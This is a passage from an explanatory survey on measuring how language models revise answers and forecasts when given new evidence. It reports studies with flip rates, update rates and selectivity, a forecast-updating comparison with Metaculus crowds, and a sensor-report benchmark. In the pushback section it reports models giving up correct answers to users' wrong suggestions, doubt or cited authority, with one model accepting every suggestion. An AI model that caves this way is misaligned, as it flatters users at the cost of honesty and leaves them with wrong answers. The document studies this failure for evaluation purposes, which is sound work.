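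### When a user disagrees

A user's objection raises both problems, because the model can see its earlier answer and the objection may be wrong. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, a model answered the question. If it was right, it then saw one of the arguments and answered again.

The seven models differed widely. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. The rates rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points when the prompt added that the model had written the argument in an earlier session, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. A claim about what a model previously wrote can therefore make it more likely to abandon a correct answer, even when it can't see the earlier session.

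This flip rate measures only resistance, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, pair it with a second rate for cases where the model should give way. They gave models 600 four-option questions. If the first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong option, and if it was wrong, the user suggested the right one. The model saw the question, its own answer and the suggestion. There are three measures:

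- Flip rate (F) = the share of correct first answers that the model abandons after a wrong suggestion
- Update rate (U) = the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects after a correct suggestion
- Selectivity (S) = U − F

| Model | Flip rate | Update rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
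| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, right or wrong, so its selectivity was zero. A model that rejected every suggestion would also score zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost the same selectivity as each other, but they made different errors. Haiku accepted nearly every correction but gave up nearly half of its correct answers, while Gemini rarely gave up a correct answer but accepted only three in five corrections.

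Which model is better depends on how often they are right to begin with. Suppose both had answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then made a suggestion about every answer, as in the test. Haiku would lose 38 correct answers and gain 20, ending with 62, while Gemini would lose 4 and gain 12, ending with 88. If both had started with only 20 correct answers, Haiku would end with about 90 and Gemini with about 66. Selectivity alone doesn't show this, so reports should always give both rates beside it.

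The update rate is often less certain than the flip rate, because strong models make few mistakes to correct. Gemini's update rate of 59% comes from only 78 answers, which include responses to three wordings of each suggestion. The two rates also come from different questions, since a model's flip rate is measured on questions it found easier than those used for its update rate.

Whether a model keeps its answer also depends on what the user says. Nee and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini as resistant because it kept 96% of its correct answers when the user suggested a specific wrong one. That description doesn't fit its response to the other two kinds of pressure they tested, in which the user expressed doubt or cited an authority who disagreed. GPT-4o-mini was right at first 79.1% of the time, but right at first and under all three kinds of pressure only 29.8% of the time, so it lost at least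 58% of its correct answers to doubt, authority or both.

These suggestions contain no reasons, so the model has nothing new to examine. To respond well, it must recognise the right answer when a user suggests it, so selectivity partly measures the model's existing knowledge. A test of how models weigh evidence would need users who give good reasons in some cases and bad ones in others.

### When the evidence should shift a probability

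News about an uncertain event seldom settles what will happen. If a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and an undecided senator announces support, the forecast might reasonably rise to 65%, but neither figure is a gold answer like "East". If the chart labels were applied with 65% as the gold answer, new forecasts of 61%, 55% and 95% would all count as noisy updates.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measure changes in a model's forecasts against changes in human forecasts. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and matched them with dated news to make 1,613 pairs. A model gave one forecast as of the day the question appeared and another as of the day of the news, with the headline added. Yuan and colleagues then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in Metaculus's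 combined human forecast over the same period.

For direction, they label each change up, down or still, and count how often the model's label matches the crowd's. For size, they use the squared difference between the two changes:

Error = (change in the model's probability − change in the crowd's probability)²

Suppose that the crowd moves from 60% to 65%. This is how five possible responses would score:

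| Model's forecast | Direction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | Right | 0 |
| 60% to 61% | Right | 0.0016 |
| 60% to 60% | Wrong | 0.0025 |
| 60% to 55% | Wrong | 0.0100 |
| 60% to 95% | Right | 0.0900 |

An evaluation has to report both squared error and whether the probability rose, fell or stayed the same. Scoring the direction alone gives the same credit for a rise to 61% as for a rise to 95%. Squared error alone would rank the fall to 55% above the rise to 95%, even though the news should have raised the probability.

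Comparing the model's change with the crowd's still leaves out where the model started. If the crowd moves from 60% to 65%, a model that moves from 90% to 95% matches that change exactly but is 30 points above the crowd's forecast both before and after. Yuan and colleagues therefore also measure whether the model's forecast ends up closer to the crowd's than it began.

Bayes' rule also gives a reason to doubt that a model at 90% should move by five points. A given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the forecaster starts. Going from 60% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 1.24, which would take a forecast of 90% only to 91.8%. When models and people start far apart, comparing changes in log odds would be fairer than comparing percentage points.

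Yuan and colleagues tested six open models with up to eight billion parameters, far weaker than today's best models. The highest agreement on direction was 35%, barely above the 33% expected from random labels. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model reached 49%. They conclude that models often get the direction right but change their forecasts too little.

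The method may explain some of this. The models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't show a rise from 60% to 63%. Any movement by the crowd counted as a change, so a model that answered "6" both times would be marked wrong. The crowd had also read all the news since the question appeared, while the model received one headline. Giving models every matched headline didn't help, but a small response to a single headline may be reasonable.

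The sizes are also hard to compare because Yuan and colleagues rescale the crowd's forecasts with a formula that leaves 50% at 0.50 but turns 100% into 0.73. A crowd that moves from 60% to 65% therefore appears to move by less than three points. A simple check would be to score a forecaster that never changes its forecast. If a model's error is no lower than that forecaster's, the model's updates have no demonstrated value.

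Using people as the reference also assumes that the crowd reacts correctly. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, avoid that assumption by inventing the evidence. In their 350 scenarios, robots and sensors report whether something is working normally, and each report comes with a stated confidence and a reliability for its source. The chance that a report is correct is:

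0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability

A report with 90% confidence from a source with a reliability of 0.5 is thus 70% likely to be correct. Starting from even odds, one such report should raise the probability of a fault to 70%, and a second, independent one should raise it to about 84%. Because the rules determine the right probability after every report, Bezerra and Yamazaki can measure how far a model's estimate is from it each time. They can therefore detect when a model goes badly wrong in the middle, even if it recovers by the end.

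They also divide the scenarios by how the model should respond. In some, strong evidence should reverse its view. In others, the evidence against its view is too weak to justify a change, or a report that arrives late describes an outdated situation. A model that always trusts the latest report would do well on the first kind and badly on the others, and a single average score could hide that difference.

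### Choosing a measure

The table matches each situation to the figures an evaluator should report and the comparison that makes them meaningful.

| Situation | Can the model see its earlier answer? | Should it believe the new evidence? | What to report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chart or image in a separate request | No | Yes | CVA, with the rates of correct, stale and noisy answers | Repeat accuracy on the original, and a new image with the same answer |
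| New image in the same conversation | Yes | Yes | Accuracy on the new image | Accuracy on that image without the earlier reply |
| Document that may be out of date | Usually not | Only while it applies | Correct answers lost to outdated documents, and wrong answers corrected by current ones | The same document, with dates before and after it stopped applying |
| Suggestion or argument from a user | Yes | Only if it is right | Flip rate and update rate, side by side | A second answer without any feedback |
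| News about an uncertain event | Usually not | In part | Direction and size of the change, with the starting forecast | A forecaster that never changes its mind |
| Series of reports from sources of known reliability | Depends on the design | In proportion to reliability | Distance from the calculated probability after each report | A simple rule, such as trusting the latest report |
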